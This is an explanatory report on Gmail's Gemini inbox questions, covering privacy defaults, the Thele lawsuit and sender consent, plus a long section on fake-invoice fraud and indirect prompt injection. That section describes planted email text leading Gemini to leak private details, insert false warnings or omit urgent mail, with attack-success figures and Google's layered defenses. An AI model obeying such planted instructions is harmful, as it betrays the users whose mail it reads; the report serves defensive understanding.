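The lists in the last column come from Google's guide for administrators and are not exhaustive. All three settings are off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, and on by default everywhere else. An American subscriber may therefore be able to ask a first inbox question without having chosen any of these settings.

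Google says users can turn off inbox questions by switching off the second setting. They can leave the first one on to keep their sorted inbox and Smart Compose, but switching off the second also removes Gemini from Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Drive.

### Is it too costly to refuse?

In *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, Hawkins (2026) objects to that last part. He likes using Gemini to build tables in Sheets but doesn't want it to read his email. With the available settings, he has to accept Gemini everywhere or give it up everywhere. If many people are in his position, the number who leave the setting on is a poor guide to how many want AI in their mail.

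Proton goes further, arguing that switching Gemini off in Gmail also disables old, basic functions such as spellchecking, which discourages people from refusing. Proton sells a rival email service and makes this argument on a page inviting readers to switch, so it has an interest in making refusal look painful. Losing Gmail's spellchecker matters less than it sounds, because most browsers have their own. Losing the sorted inbox would bother many people more. Someone who follows the common advice to switch everything off will find years of promotions mixed in with their personal mail, though Google's instructions for stopping inbox questions don't require switching everything off.

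Google has replied that users have a choice. When it split an older control into the current settings for Workspace and for other Google products, it said the change gave people "more choice and control over their data", as 9to5Google reported. After the January launch, it said on X that users can opt out of the new features, according to HotHardware's *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make* (2026). Both statements are true, but neither explains why someone with a personal account can't turn off Gemini in Gmail alone.

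Hawkins says in Google's defense that many people just want to disable AI altogether, and a single switch makes that simple. But Google could keep that switch and add separate ones beneath it. In organizations on supported plans, administrators can already switch Gemini on or off separately in Gmail, Drive, Docs, Meet and Chat, so the obstacle for personal accounts is probably not technical.

### What administrators control

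An administrator can switch off Gemini in Gmail for everyone the setting covers. For smart features, though, the administrator can set only a default, which each employee can override, and a change may take up to 24 hours to reach everyone.

According to Google, if a law firm stops Workspace Intelligence from searching Drive but leaves Gmail on, an inbox question shouldn't bring in documents unless the employee names them. Google recommends leaving every source on for the best results, though it has a commercial interest in giving that advice.

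Whatever the administrator chooses, Gemini can retrieve only what the person asking already has permission to open. That keeps one employee's mail out of another's answers, but it offers less protection when a firm has been careless with permissions. If someone once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, an employee who would never have found the file might now get it in reply to an innocent question.

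An organization can use client-side encryption, in which the customer holds the keys, for material that Gemini should never read. Google is technically unable to read this content, so it can't use it in an overview. Administrators can also stop Gemini from retrieving files that a user isn't allowed to download, print or copy.

When Google added Gemini to its business plans without requiring a separate purchase, a reporter at 404 Media tried to disable it for the publication and found that doing so wasn't straightforward.

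### The dispute of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 Dave Jones, who posts as EEVblog, warned on X that Gmail had automatically opted everyone in to letting it use their private messages and attachments to train AI models. The next day the security company Malwarebytes published a similar warning. VICE's *Google Says Gmail Doesn’t Use Your Emails to Train Its AI* (2025) traces the uproar to Malwarebytes, but Jones posted his warning a day earlier.

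Google answered on 21 November in a post that BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* (2025) reproduces. The company said that it hadn't changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years, and that it didn't use Gmail content to train Gemini.

Malwarebytes corrected its article a day later. Malwarebytes' *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025) now explains that the settings weren't new, but that Google had recently reworded and moved them, and that the company had contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding". (The correction was incomplete. Further down, the article still warns readers to switch off both settings "or AI training may continue".)

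The critics had no evidence for their claim about training. They had inferred it from a vague phrase, "smart features", while Google was adding Gemini across its products. The correction relies on Google's documentation and other reporting, so it shows that the accusation was unfounded but doesn't independently confirm Google's denial.

The critics had a stronger case about defaults. ZDNet found every setting switched on in three accounts, two of which it had created to check. BGR's reporter looked at three others. Smart features were still off in one where he had disabled them long ago, and another had them on for Gmail but not for Workspace. He concluded that Google didn't seem to be enabling the features without consent. The account where they were still off does support Google's statement that it hadn't changed people's settings. But Google can leave existing settings alone and still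 turn the features on by default in new accounts, whose owners never agreed to them in any ordinary sense.

The regional rule may have exceptions too. Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, reports finding smart features turned on in one of his accounts, although Google says they are off in the EU. This is a single case, and he may have turned them on years earlier and forgotten.

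### Thele v. Google

Thomas Thele had already filed a proposed class action against Google over the same defaults, in a federal court in California that November. According to National Law Review, the complaint alleges that Google has had Gemini on by default since 10 October 2025, while still presenting the setting as a choice with the words "When you turn this setting on, you agree". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the suit accuses Google of using Gemini to exploit the entire history of its users' private communications, including every email and attachment.

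In January 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs, by then two Google users, hadn't alleged that anyone had accessed their data or that they had been harmed (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*). Judge Noel Wise agreed on 7 July. The plaintiffs had described what Gemini could do with their mail but hadn't identified any personal data it had actually used. In US federal courts, people who can't show a concrete injury have no standing to sue, even if their legal argument is good.

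The judge therefore didn't decide whether Google needed consent. Wen (2026), a lawyer whose firm defends companies in privacy cases, expects the reasoning to matter in other AI lawsuits, because plaintiffs will have to allege what a tool did, not only what it could do. That standard is hard for users to meet when Google holds the records of what Gemini processed.

It may be getting easier for users to show that Gemini used their data. The judge noted that the plaintiffs hadn't observed this, for example through "personalized suggestions", according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Free accounts now get thread summaries, so a user who never chose the setting may find a summary above a private conversation. That user has seen Gemini use their data, although a court might still ask what harm it did.

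The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had done so, again accusing Google of switching Gemini on by default while presenting it as a choice. The main question in the case was still undecided in late summer.

### Why not Europe or Japan?

Google doesn't appear to have explained why personal accounts in Europe and Japan can't ask inbox questions. It comes closest in *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, a page for administrators about the settings that are off by default in those places. The page describes the settings as a way to "help support compliance requirements" but doesn't name a law.

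Several laws could apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data. According to its notice, Google relies on users' consent to provide smart features in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. Under the GDPR, a company can't presume consent from a default setting. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, and Switzerland has a similar law. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages. Japan also has a data protection law, and its telecommunications law protects the secrecy of communications.

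Google relies on a different legal basis to improve the features: its own and others' "legitimate interests". Someone in Berlin who switches on smart features therefore agrees to let Gmail use their mail to provide those features, and Google may then also use it to improve them. The only way to opt out that the notice describes is to switch the features off again.

These laws explain the default settings quite well, but they don't explain the missing feature nearly as well. The same Berliner can switch the settings on and get thread summaries, which also involve Gemini reading personal mail. If consent is enough for a summary, it isn't obvious why it wouldn't be enough for an answer. Google's lawyers may see more risk in questions because they let Gemini draw on the whole mailbox, not just one open conversation. Google may also be launching later in places where a launch takes more legal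 work.

Users with work accounts in Berlin do get to ask questions of their inbox, and European data law is a plausible reason. It distinguishes between an organization that decides why to process data and a supplier that acts on its instructions. Under a Workspace contract, Google is mostly the supplier, so more of the responsibility falls on the employer. Google bears that responsibility alone for personal accounts.

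The EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms combine data from different services, is probably less important. Google mentions it only in connection with the setting for other Google products, and inbox questions don't need that setting.

### The people who wrote the emails

The plumber who emailed a customer a quote never agreed to let Gemini read it. The customer's settings determine whether Gemini may do so, and Google describes no way for a sender to keep an ordinary email out of an overview.

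Even before AI Overviews, the customer could search for the email, forward it or read it aloud to a friend, and Google's spam filter processed it on arrival. Most senders accept that recipients can do more or less what they like with an email.

Inbox questions make old mail much easier to use. Suppose a friend has mentioned her marriage in passing in forty emails over ten years. A keyword search would find some of them, and few people would bother to read them all. The recipient can now ask Gmail what she has said about her marriage and may get a paragraph in reply. She won't see that paragraph, so she can't correct it if it is wrong. Juicer, Google's older extraction system, was designed to skip personal messages like these, but inbox questions are meant to cover them.

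Google's privacy promises are also addressed to the mailbox owner. The promise not to train Gemini on a person's emails presumably covers the ones they receive, but the owner can waive it. If the customer connects Gmail to Personal Intelligence, Google may use the plumber's words for training with only the customer's permission.

Senders may have more of a legal case than this suggests. The 1967 California statute in the Thele suit prohibits secretly recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved, and the ePrivacy Directive refers to the consent of "the users concerned", which could include the sender. One reason Judge Wise gave for refusing the plaintiffs an injunction was that they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature". That reason wouldn't apply to someone who only writes to Gmail users, because they have no feature to disable.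 However, they would find it even harder than the plaintiffs did to show that Gemini had read anything they wrote.

A related case may indicate how courts see people in this position. Californians who phoned companies' customer service lines are suing Google over an AI product the companies used, and accuse it of accessing and learning the contents of their calls. Like the plumber, they hadn't chosen Google's software. In September Google was still trying to have the case dismissed, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

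Senders may adapt in the meantime. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that AI Inbox will prompt people "to write in ways that work well for AI, rather than for other people". A plumber, for example, could simply put the words "plumber", "quote" and "bathroom" in the subject line.

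## Can a received email distort the answer?

A received email can distort the answer because Gmail answers from whatever is in the mailbox, and anyone who knows the address can add something to it. A hostile email can carry text that tries to direct the model, which is called indirect prompt injection, or it can contain a lie, such as false bank details, that Gmail finds and repeats. Google has built several layers of defense against planted instructions, but most of them do little against a convincing fake invoice.

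### Text from strangers

A company that builds a question-answering system for its own manuals can choose which documents to include. Gmail users have much less control over what is in their mailbox. Plumbers, banks and strangers can add text to it without the user's permission, and any of that text may end up in an answer.

The spam filter is the first check. *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (Google, 2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. At exactly 99.9%, one in every 1,000 attempts would still arrive. Those attempts probably aren't typical, because a message sent to millions of people is easier to filter than one that a fraudster wrote for a single business to look like its normal mail.

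Keyword search only matches the text of an email, so a false email can appear in the results but can't affect how the search works. Gemini, by contrast, receives Google's instructions, the user's question and the emails together as text in one prompt. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain that current models don't perfectly distinguish between instructions, which they should trust, and data, which they shouldn't.

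Training makes a model likely to follow the user's question and treat the emails only as source material. But the model learns this tendency from examples, and the software doesn't strictly enforce it. Better models don't necessarily fix the problem. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack.

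### A fake invoice in the answer

A fraudster can distort the answer without giving the model any instructions. Suppose a small business buys from Sandbox Supplies, the supplier in Google's own example. On 4 May the supplier emails a genuine invoice for 1,800, payable to an account ending in 4417. On 19 May the owner receives and skims another email under the supplier's name, announcing a change of bank and a new account ending in 9052.

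In June the owner asks Gmail how to pay the Sandbox Supplies invoice. A good search finds both emails, since both are about paying this supplier. Gemini then has an old account number and a newer one. The later email appears to replace the earlier one, as it would with a rescheduled flight. The overview directs the 1,800 payment to the account ending in 9052.

Gmail has made no mistake in retrieval or reading. The answer is wrong because the email is false.

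The citation lets the owner open the email of 19 May and confirm that the overview quoted the account number correctly. They will also see the sender's address, which may be one letter off, and any warning that Gmail has placed on the message. If they open the invoice of 4 May as well, they will notice that the account numbers differ, but an overview that cites only the later email gives them no reason to do so.

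Sometimes there is nothing suspicious to see. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* summarizes advice from Australia's cybersecurity agency, which counts this kind of payment fraud among the most common threats to small businesses. Criminals either imitate a supplier's email account or break into the real one. In the second case, the address is correct and the message may even sit in a genuine conversation. No email can show who owns the account ending in 9052. The owner has to phone the supplier, using a number they already had. (Asking Gmail for the number is a bad idea, because the fraudster may have put one in the same email.)

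A question about unpaid invoices has a slightly different problem. Suppose the supplier has sent six genuine invoices and the business has paid four. A fake seventh invoice would also have no payment confirmation, so a search that finds every email will list three outstanding invoices, one of them fake. A less thorough search might miss the fake one.

The overview also removes clues that might have made the owner suspicious, such as a clumsy logo, an odd greeting or a pushy tone. It keeps only the amount and the account number. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*, which discusses planted instructions, says people are unlikely to question a summary that comes from Google's own AI.

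This gets worse with time, because someone who recognized the fraud in May but left the email in the mailbox may have forgotten that it was fraudulent by the time an overview repeats it. Reporting the email as phishing should help, since Google keeps Gemini from using mail it has identified as phishing, at least in work accounts.

Researchers at Forcepoint, a security company, have tested whether a forged email conversation can change an AI-written summary. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, it did, even though the conversation contained no hidden text and nothing that looked like a command. 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, reports that false amounts and dates reached the summary in a study of six conditions and 60 runs. This doesn't establish that Gmail's summaries would do the same, but it would be surprising if they never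 did, because a summarizer is meant to repeat what the messages contain and usually has no independent record of the right amount.

Ahmed describes the forged conversation as indirect prompt injection. An email that gives the model no instructions seems closer to ordinary fraud, and a filter that looks for instructions will not catch it.

### Instructions for the model

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to make Gemini do something other than answer the question. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) describes a researcher's demonstration that an email could make Gemini's summary include a false warning. Google replied that it had updated its models to recognize such text and block phishing links. It also said it had seen no sign of anyone using the technique in real attacks, according to Android Central.

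Google was less accommodating that October, after another researcher had found a different way to hide instructions in emails and calendar invitations. It treated the problem as social engineering, meaning a trick played on a person, which left users responsible for spotting it (Android Authority, *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw*, 2025). That label suits a fake invoice, but it fits hidden instructions badly because users can't see them.

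By 2026 criminals were trying this too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. These emails don't show that the approach works on Gmail.

A false warning is visible, but planted text might also make a model leave something out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user sees a normal summary. As far as Google has described them, Gmail's overviews don't mark mail as read, but an omission would be just as hard to notice there.

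### Google's layers of defense

*Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Google protects Gemini in Workspace and in the Gemini app. Google published it seven months before launching inbox questions, so it doesn't discuss them, but the same protections very probably apply. The last column of this table is an inference from how each layer works.

| Layer | What it does | Would it stop the fake bank details? |
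|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing filter | Keeps suspicious mail out of the inbox | Yes, if it recognizes the fraud |
| Content classifiers | Look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and exclude them | Probably not, as there are no instructions |
| Model training | Teaches Gemini to ignore instructions in the material it reads | Probably not |
| Security reminders | Surround the material with text telling Gemini to stick to the user's task | No, since the task is to report the details |
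| Link and image handling | Removes suspicious links and doesn't load outside images | Only if the fraud depends on a link |
| User confirmation | Asks the user before certain risky actions | No, since the user pays outside Gmail |
| Security notices | Tell the user when Google has stopped an attack | Only if another layer catches it |

The classifiers are separate machine-learning models that Google trained on a catalog of known attacks. If they find malicious instructions in one of several emails, Gemini can leave that email out and answer from the others. It may also not answer at all. For example, Google says on its help page about malicious content that a user who asks for a summary of several messages may get no response, for safety reasons, if one of them is malicious.

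Refusing to answer is safer than repeating an attacker's text, but a hostile sender who can't make Gemini give a false answer about an invoice might still be able to stop it from answering questions about that invoice. Google says Gemini warns the user that the content has security risks, so the user should at least know to switch to an ordinary search.

Links get their own layer of defense because they can take the user to a fake login page or carry private information in the web address to whoever runs the site. Google checks links against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces a bad one in a Gmail summary with the words "suspicious link removed". The original email presumably still contains the link, so a user who follows the citation to check the answer may find it there.

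Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, calls the problem "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Google learns of new attacks from its testers, outside researchers rewarded for reporting flaws, and public reports. It reproduces each attack, generates variants with AI, and uses them to retrain its classifiers and improve Gemini. It can also change its rules on links, confirmations and combinations of tools by editing a configuration, which is much faster than retraining a model.

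Google tests a defense by simulating attacks on apps including Gmail and Docs, with the defense on and then off. This is the right test because it covers the whole product, not just the model. But Gavish reports only that training has reduced the success rate of attacks, without giving the rate before or after.

### How well did Gemini resist attacks?

The most detailed public figures come from the 2025 evaluation by Shi and colleagues. They gave Gemini two tools, one for fetching email and one for sending it, and an invented conversation containing a private detail, such as a passport number. In the conversation, the user asked for a summary of their last email, which contained planted text meant to make Gemini send the private detail to an attacker. The researchers counted the attack as successful only if Gemini used the sending tool with the attacker's address and the correct detail.

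For each scenario, the team created 2,000 such conversations, each with a different history and number. Three automated methods improved the planted text by trial and error on some of the conversations. The team then tested each method's best text on conversations that the method hadn't used, since a real attacker wouldn't know what the victim had been discussing. In a second scenario, the text arrived in a calendar event.

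The team compared the smaller Flash versions of Gemini 2.0, which had no special defenses, and Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses.

| Source of the planted text | Measure | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Most successful of the three methods | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Average of the three methods | 80.3% | 32.9% |
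| Calendar event | Most successful of the three methods | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Average of the three methods | 98.5% | 51.4% |

Training helped, but the strongest attack still worked more than half the time by email and almost every time by calendar. The team had included the email tools in the training data and deliberately left out the calendar tools, so the calendar results show that protection against the strongest attack hardly carried over to new tools.

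When the team reused 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The success rate reached 94.6% only when the attack methods were tuned on Gemini 2.5 itself. Defenders who test only against attacks designed for older models will therefore tend to overestimate their defenses. Tuning was also cheap, as a highly successful attack text against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce.

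Combining defenses worked far better than training alone. The team added a warning after the untrusted text, telling Gemini not to expose private information. With the warning, the strongest attack in the calendar scenario succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Most of the improvement evidently came from this one well-placed warning. But the warning addressed exactly what the attack was trying to do, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it fits this simple test too closely. It also might not stop Gemini from repeating a false bank account number.

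The real risk to someone asking about a plumber is lower than the percentages in the table, because the team tested the model without the other protections in Google's products, and the planted text always reached it. In Gmail, a hostile email has to get past the spam filter and then be among the few emails that the search selects. (For a thread summary, it only has to get past the spam filter.)

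On the other hand, the test required Gemini to produce one exact action. Getting a misleading sentence into an overview may be easier for an attacker because many different wordings would work, but the evaluation doesn't measure that.

### Newer results

In a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). In 32 of the scenarios, participants had to make the model do something harmful and also keep its final response from revealing the attack.

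These rates look much lower than DeepMind's mainly because they count every attempt, including beginners' failures and early drafts, while DeepMind reported the best text each method found. Unlike a stranger sending an email, the participants could also read the conversation beforehand and see how the model responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

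Two benchmarks have since covered newer Gemini models. *LivePI* (2026) tested five models working as agents, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Email was a fairly weak route, whereas attacks through group chats worked on all five models.

*INFUSE* (2026), from October, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% across the models it tested, as judged by a language model. The rate was 20.2% (19 of 94 runs) for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 41.9% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. The two models didn't face all the same attacks, so size may not explain the gap, but the gap is still a reason to care which model Google uses in Gmail's search bar.

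Planted text also disrupted tasks when the attack itself failed. In *INFUSE*, Gemini 3 Flash Preview completed 32.5% of its tasks without an attack and 18.1% with one. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted better, with an attack success rate of 8.4%, but its task completion still fell from 75% to 52.6%. Similarly, an inbox overview could decline to follow the instructions in a hostile email but still give a worse answer because of it.

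All these Gemini results predate Gemini 4 and come from agents that could take actions, not from AI Overviews. They don't show how often a received email would distort an answer in Gmail, which adds its own filters and gives the model a much simpler task. But they make it hard to believe that improvements in newer models have been enough to solve the problem.

### Why an answer is safer than an action

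In the DeepMind test, Gemini was able to leak the passport number because it had a tool for sending email. An AI Overview answers a question by putting text on the user's screen. Even if planted text leads Gemini to try to send a password to a stranger, the attack fails when Gemini has no way to send anything.

An assistant that can send mail, open links or change a calendar has no such limit, so it depends much more on the model's judgment and on user confirmation. Google says, for example, that deleting a calendar event may require the user's approval. That works as long as the user reads the request before clicking, but someone who approves twenty harmless requests a week may not look closely at the next one.

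Overviews can have effects beyond the text of the answer in a few ways. If Gmail loaded an outside image in an answer, the request for the image could carry information out of the mailbox without the user clicking anything. This is why Google doesn't load such images in Gemini's responses. Links are less dangerous because the user has to click them. The "Remind me" button in a thread summary also needs a click, and the worst it could do is remind someone of a false deadline.

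An overview can't transfer 1,800 to the account ending in 9052, but the business owner can, and banks often can't recover a payment that a customer made willingly. The overview's lack of tools therefore offers little protection against fake invoices, though it does give the owner time to phone Sandbox Supplies before paying.

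## How does it compare with other ways to question a mailbox?

The Gmail search bar suits a single question whose answer is in an email. Google's other tools can hold a conversation, work from emails the user picks in advance, or combine mail with photos and files. One of them is free in the United States. Microsoft has a similar product for Outlook mailboxes, and outside assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can search Gmail with the user's permission. Ordinary search is still the best way to find every email that meets an exact condition.

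### The side panel

The Gemini side panel opens next to the mail when the user clicks "Ask Gemini". It answers the same kinds of questions as the search bar, such as when a package will arrive. According to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*, the panel can also look in Drive files and the user's main calendar, draft a reply, and create an event.

The panel is better than the search bar for people who want the emails themselves but don't know the search operators. If they ask for a colleague's emails from last week, Gemini runs an ordinary Gmail search and loads the results. They can also ask follow-up questions, but they lose the conversation if they refresh the browser or reopen Gmail.

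The side panel also works in more languages. In May, Google listed 29 for the panel and only English for inbox questions, so an employee in São Paulo with an eligible work plan can ask the panel about a supplier in Portuguese without switching Gmail to English first.

But Google seems to be retiring the panel for some paying subscribers. AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US "may no longer see" it because Google wants to put AI directly into Gmail, and Google points them to features like AI Overviews instead. Google describes no way to ask an AI Overview a follow-up question, so subscribers who lose the panel may also lose the ability to ask follow-ups.

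### Ask Gemini in Drive

Ask Gemini in Drive is a chat page for longer research. Since 3 June 2026, users have been able to add email threads to a chat as sources, along with files and folders, according to Google's *Gmail as a source in Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available* (2026).

This helps with the invoice question. The small business owner opens Gemini in Drive and clicks "Add from Gmail", which opens a search box for finding threads by keyword, as Android Authority describes. They type "Sandbox Supplies", add the threads with the invoices and payment confirmations, and ask which invoices are still unpaid. Gemini no longer has to find the right emails. The owner might still overlook one, but they have seen the list they chose from, which an AI Overview wouldn't show them.

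To limit Gemini to those threads, the owner should check the search settings. In a new chat, Gemini also searches Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar by default, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Drive for research & analysis*. This helps with an open question about a project, but it could bring in a draft invoice that the owner left out on purpose.

Gemini's citations are better too. It puts a small number at the end of a sentence, and tapping the number shows the source for that sentence. A sentence about Pete the plumber's 4,200 quote for the bathroom would have its own citation, while the citations in Google's plumber example all come at the end of the answer. Google also saves the conversation, so the owner can come back to it next month, when two more invoices have arrived.

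All this takes more effort than typing a question in Gmail, and would be a waste of time for someone who only needs a tracking number. It can also cost more. An individual needs AI Pro at $19.99 a month rather than AI Plus at $4.99, and a company needs at least Business Standard.

Drive's search bar also shows AI Overviews. Users can go from a short answer there to a longer conversation with one click, according to Google (2026). A similar link would improve Gmail.

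### Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app

Some questions need information from outside the mailbox. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing in line at a tire shop without knowing his minivan's tire size or license plate number. Gemini suggested tires after finding family road trips in Google Photos, read the plate number from a picture, and searched Gmail to help identify the van's exact trim. Gmail's search bar could have helped only with the trim.

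Personal Intelligence can search Gmail, Photos, YouTube and the user's Google Search activity. It is off by default, and the user chooses which apps to connect. Gemini is designed to show where an answer came from, and if it doesn't, the user can ask for the source.

Personal Intelligence can also be cheaper. Google launched it on 14 January for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US, and *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) announced its expansion there in March. The expansion included people without a paid plan, according to MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026), so an American can put the plumber question to the Gemini app for free instead of paying $4.99 a month. The privacy terms are different, though. Woodward says Google doesn't train directly on the inbox but does train on things like prompts and responses,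 after filtering or obscuring personal data. Those responses may well repeat what an email said.

In April, paying subscribers got Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide*. Subscribers in Japan who can't ask questions in Gmail's search bar can therefore apparently ask them in the Gemini app, which makes the legal explanation for Gmail's country limits a little harder to believe.

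Using more information about the user creates new kinds of error. Woodward warns of "over-personalization". For example, if a parent has many photos of golf courses because their son plays, Gemini may wrongly conclude that the parent loves golf. Such guesses don't help someone who only wants a plumber's name, and the narrower search bar is less likely to make them.

Google also warns that the Gemini app may answer from an older email when there is a more recent one, and that it can't count the items in a mailbox or look at images in Gmail. To connect Gmail, the user must turn on the smart-features setting for other Google products and let Gemini keep a record of their activity.

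Personal Intelligence isn't available for work accounts, but employees can still use a simpler connection to find information from Gmail in the Gemini app. Google made this connection available by default unless an administrator had already changed the setting (Google, 2025).

### Gmail Live

Gmail Live answers spoken questions about the inbox. The user taps an icon in the search bar and talks. Google began a beta test in June and released the feature on 3 September to AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers, in the Gmail app for Android and iOS.

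Gmail Live's main advantage over typing is that a follow-up question can depend on the first. Engadget's *Google rolls out AI-powered voice capabilities for Gmail, Docs and Keep* gives the example of a parent who asks when their child's next school event is, then asks, "Does he need to bring anything for the field trip?" In the search bar, the parent would have to name the school and the trip again. Users can also interrupt an answer or change the subject without starting a new session, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live* (2026).

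Gmail Live shows a transcript on screen with links to the source emails. Someone standing in a kitchen can use the links to check the answer, but someone driving can't do so safely. It therefore works well for a question about pajama day but poorly for information that needs checking, such as a supplier's bank details.

Kim (2026), in *Use your voice to get more done in Gmail, Docs, and Keep*, suggests asking Gmail Live for a flight's gate number. This is an odd choice, because airlines often assign or change gates shortly before departure, and the airport's departure board is a better source. Kim describes Gmail Live as scanning the inbox, so unless it also looks up the flight's live status, as Google's web search did in 2013, it can only repeat the gate in the latest email.

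Google began rolling out Gmail Live to paid work accounts on 15 October. According to a copy of Google's announcement in Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes*, Gmail Live now shows a card with the source email at every turn of the conversation and lets users choose its voice. Mehta notes that it doesn't yet work on Android tablets.

It isn't clear who outside the US can use the feature. 9to5Google reported in September that it was available in English worldwide, but Google's October announcement, which covers both personal subscriptions and work plans, limits it to people in the US who use Gmail in US English. Google's announcement is safer to rely on because it is later and first-hand.

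### Copilot in Outlook

Microsoft's Copilot does much the same for Outlook. The user types a question in the search box, such as which seat they have on the flight to London. Outlook shows an ordinary list of results and a "Search with Copilot" option, and the full answer appears in a side pane with links to the source emails, according to Office Watch's *Outlook Immersive Search*. For corporate users, the search also covers files and Teams data.

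Copilot users can also include several conditions in a question, such as asking for emails from an accountant in the last month with a PDF attached, but Copilot then has to interpret those conditions correctly. In Gmail's search bar, users have to choose between operators and an AI answer.

Microsoft has been working on a search feature even closer to Google's design. *Outlook* (2026), an entry in Microsoft's product roadmap, describes short AI summaries at the top of Outlook's search results, with a button to continue in Copilot chat. The feature was still in development in August.

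The bigger difference is that Copilot can act on the mail. It can archive, flag or delete messages, create folders and set up rules for incoming mail. Microsoft requires confirmation only when a command affects more than five emails. This saves clicks when someone is clearing out newsletters, but a misunderstood command could delete five emails before the user notices, whereas an AI Overview in Gmail can't delete any.

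According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*, Copilot works only on the user's primary mailbox, not on archive, group or shared mailboxes, and can't read emails encrypted with S/MIME, a common standard for secure mail. It couldn't, for example, identify unpaid invoices in a company's shared accounts mailbox, or find last year's plumber if last year's mail had moved to an archive mailbox.

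Copilot in Outlook works only with mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's own mail service, so it does not work with a Gmail account that someone has added to Outlook. Copilot is a reason to choose one email provider over another, but few people would move years of mail to get it.

Microsoft and Office Watch disagree about who can use Copilot chat in Outlook. According to Microsoft's page, last updated in February, it works only with work and school accounts, and only in the new Outlook for Windows and on the web. Office Watch reports that individuals can also use it to search their mailboxes, and that it works in classic Outlook and on the Mac too. Both say it requires an eligible license.

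### Apple's plans

Apple has planned a version of its assistant, Siri, that can read a person's emails, messages, files and photos. In March MacRumors reported that Apple had delayed the features several times and might not release them until near the end of 2026.

When Apple previewed these features in 2024, it described an index stored on the device, not in a company's data center. Such an index could include text messages, which Gmail doesn't have. If the plumber sent the quote by text, this kind of assistant could find it. But a phone can only index the emails it has downloaded, which may not be all of a large, old mailbox.

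### How an outside assistant searches Gmail

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced ways to connect ChatGPT and Claude to Gmail. Outside companies can't use Google's index directly, so their assistants have to go through the Gmail API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests to a mailbox with the owner's permission.

For the plumber question, an assistant might start with a search such as `{plumber plumbing quote estimate} after:2025/01/01 before:2026/01/01`. (The curly brackets match emails that contain any of the words.) The API accepts the same operators as Gmail's search box. It returns a list of identifiers for the matching emails, and the assistant requests the text of the ones it selects. If none contains the quote, it can try again with "bathroom" or "invoice".

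Besides keyword search, Google's own tools can use Google's data about the emails a person opens and, at least in work accounts, embeddings. An outside assistant using the Gmail API can search only by keyword, so it has to guess the sender's words, though it can try several synonyms.

It can also combine a question with exact filters, which users of Gmail's search bar can't do, and it can spend a minute on several searches, while a search bar has to respond within seconds. The agents in Corbitt's test did well on Enron's mail with keyword search alone, so working without Google's index needn't be a serious handicap.

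For an invoice question, the number of searches an assistant will run is likely to matter more than which company trained it, because the model made little difference in the Enron test by Chen and colleagues.

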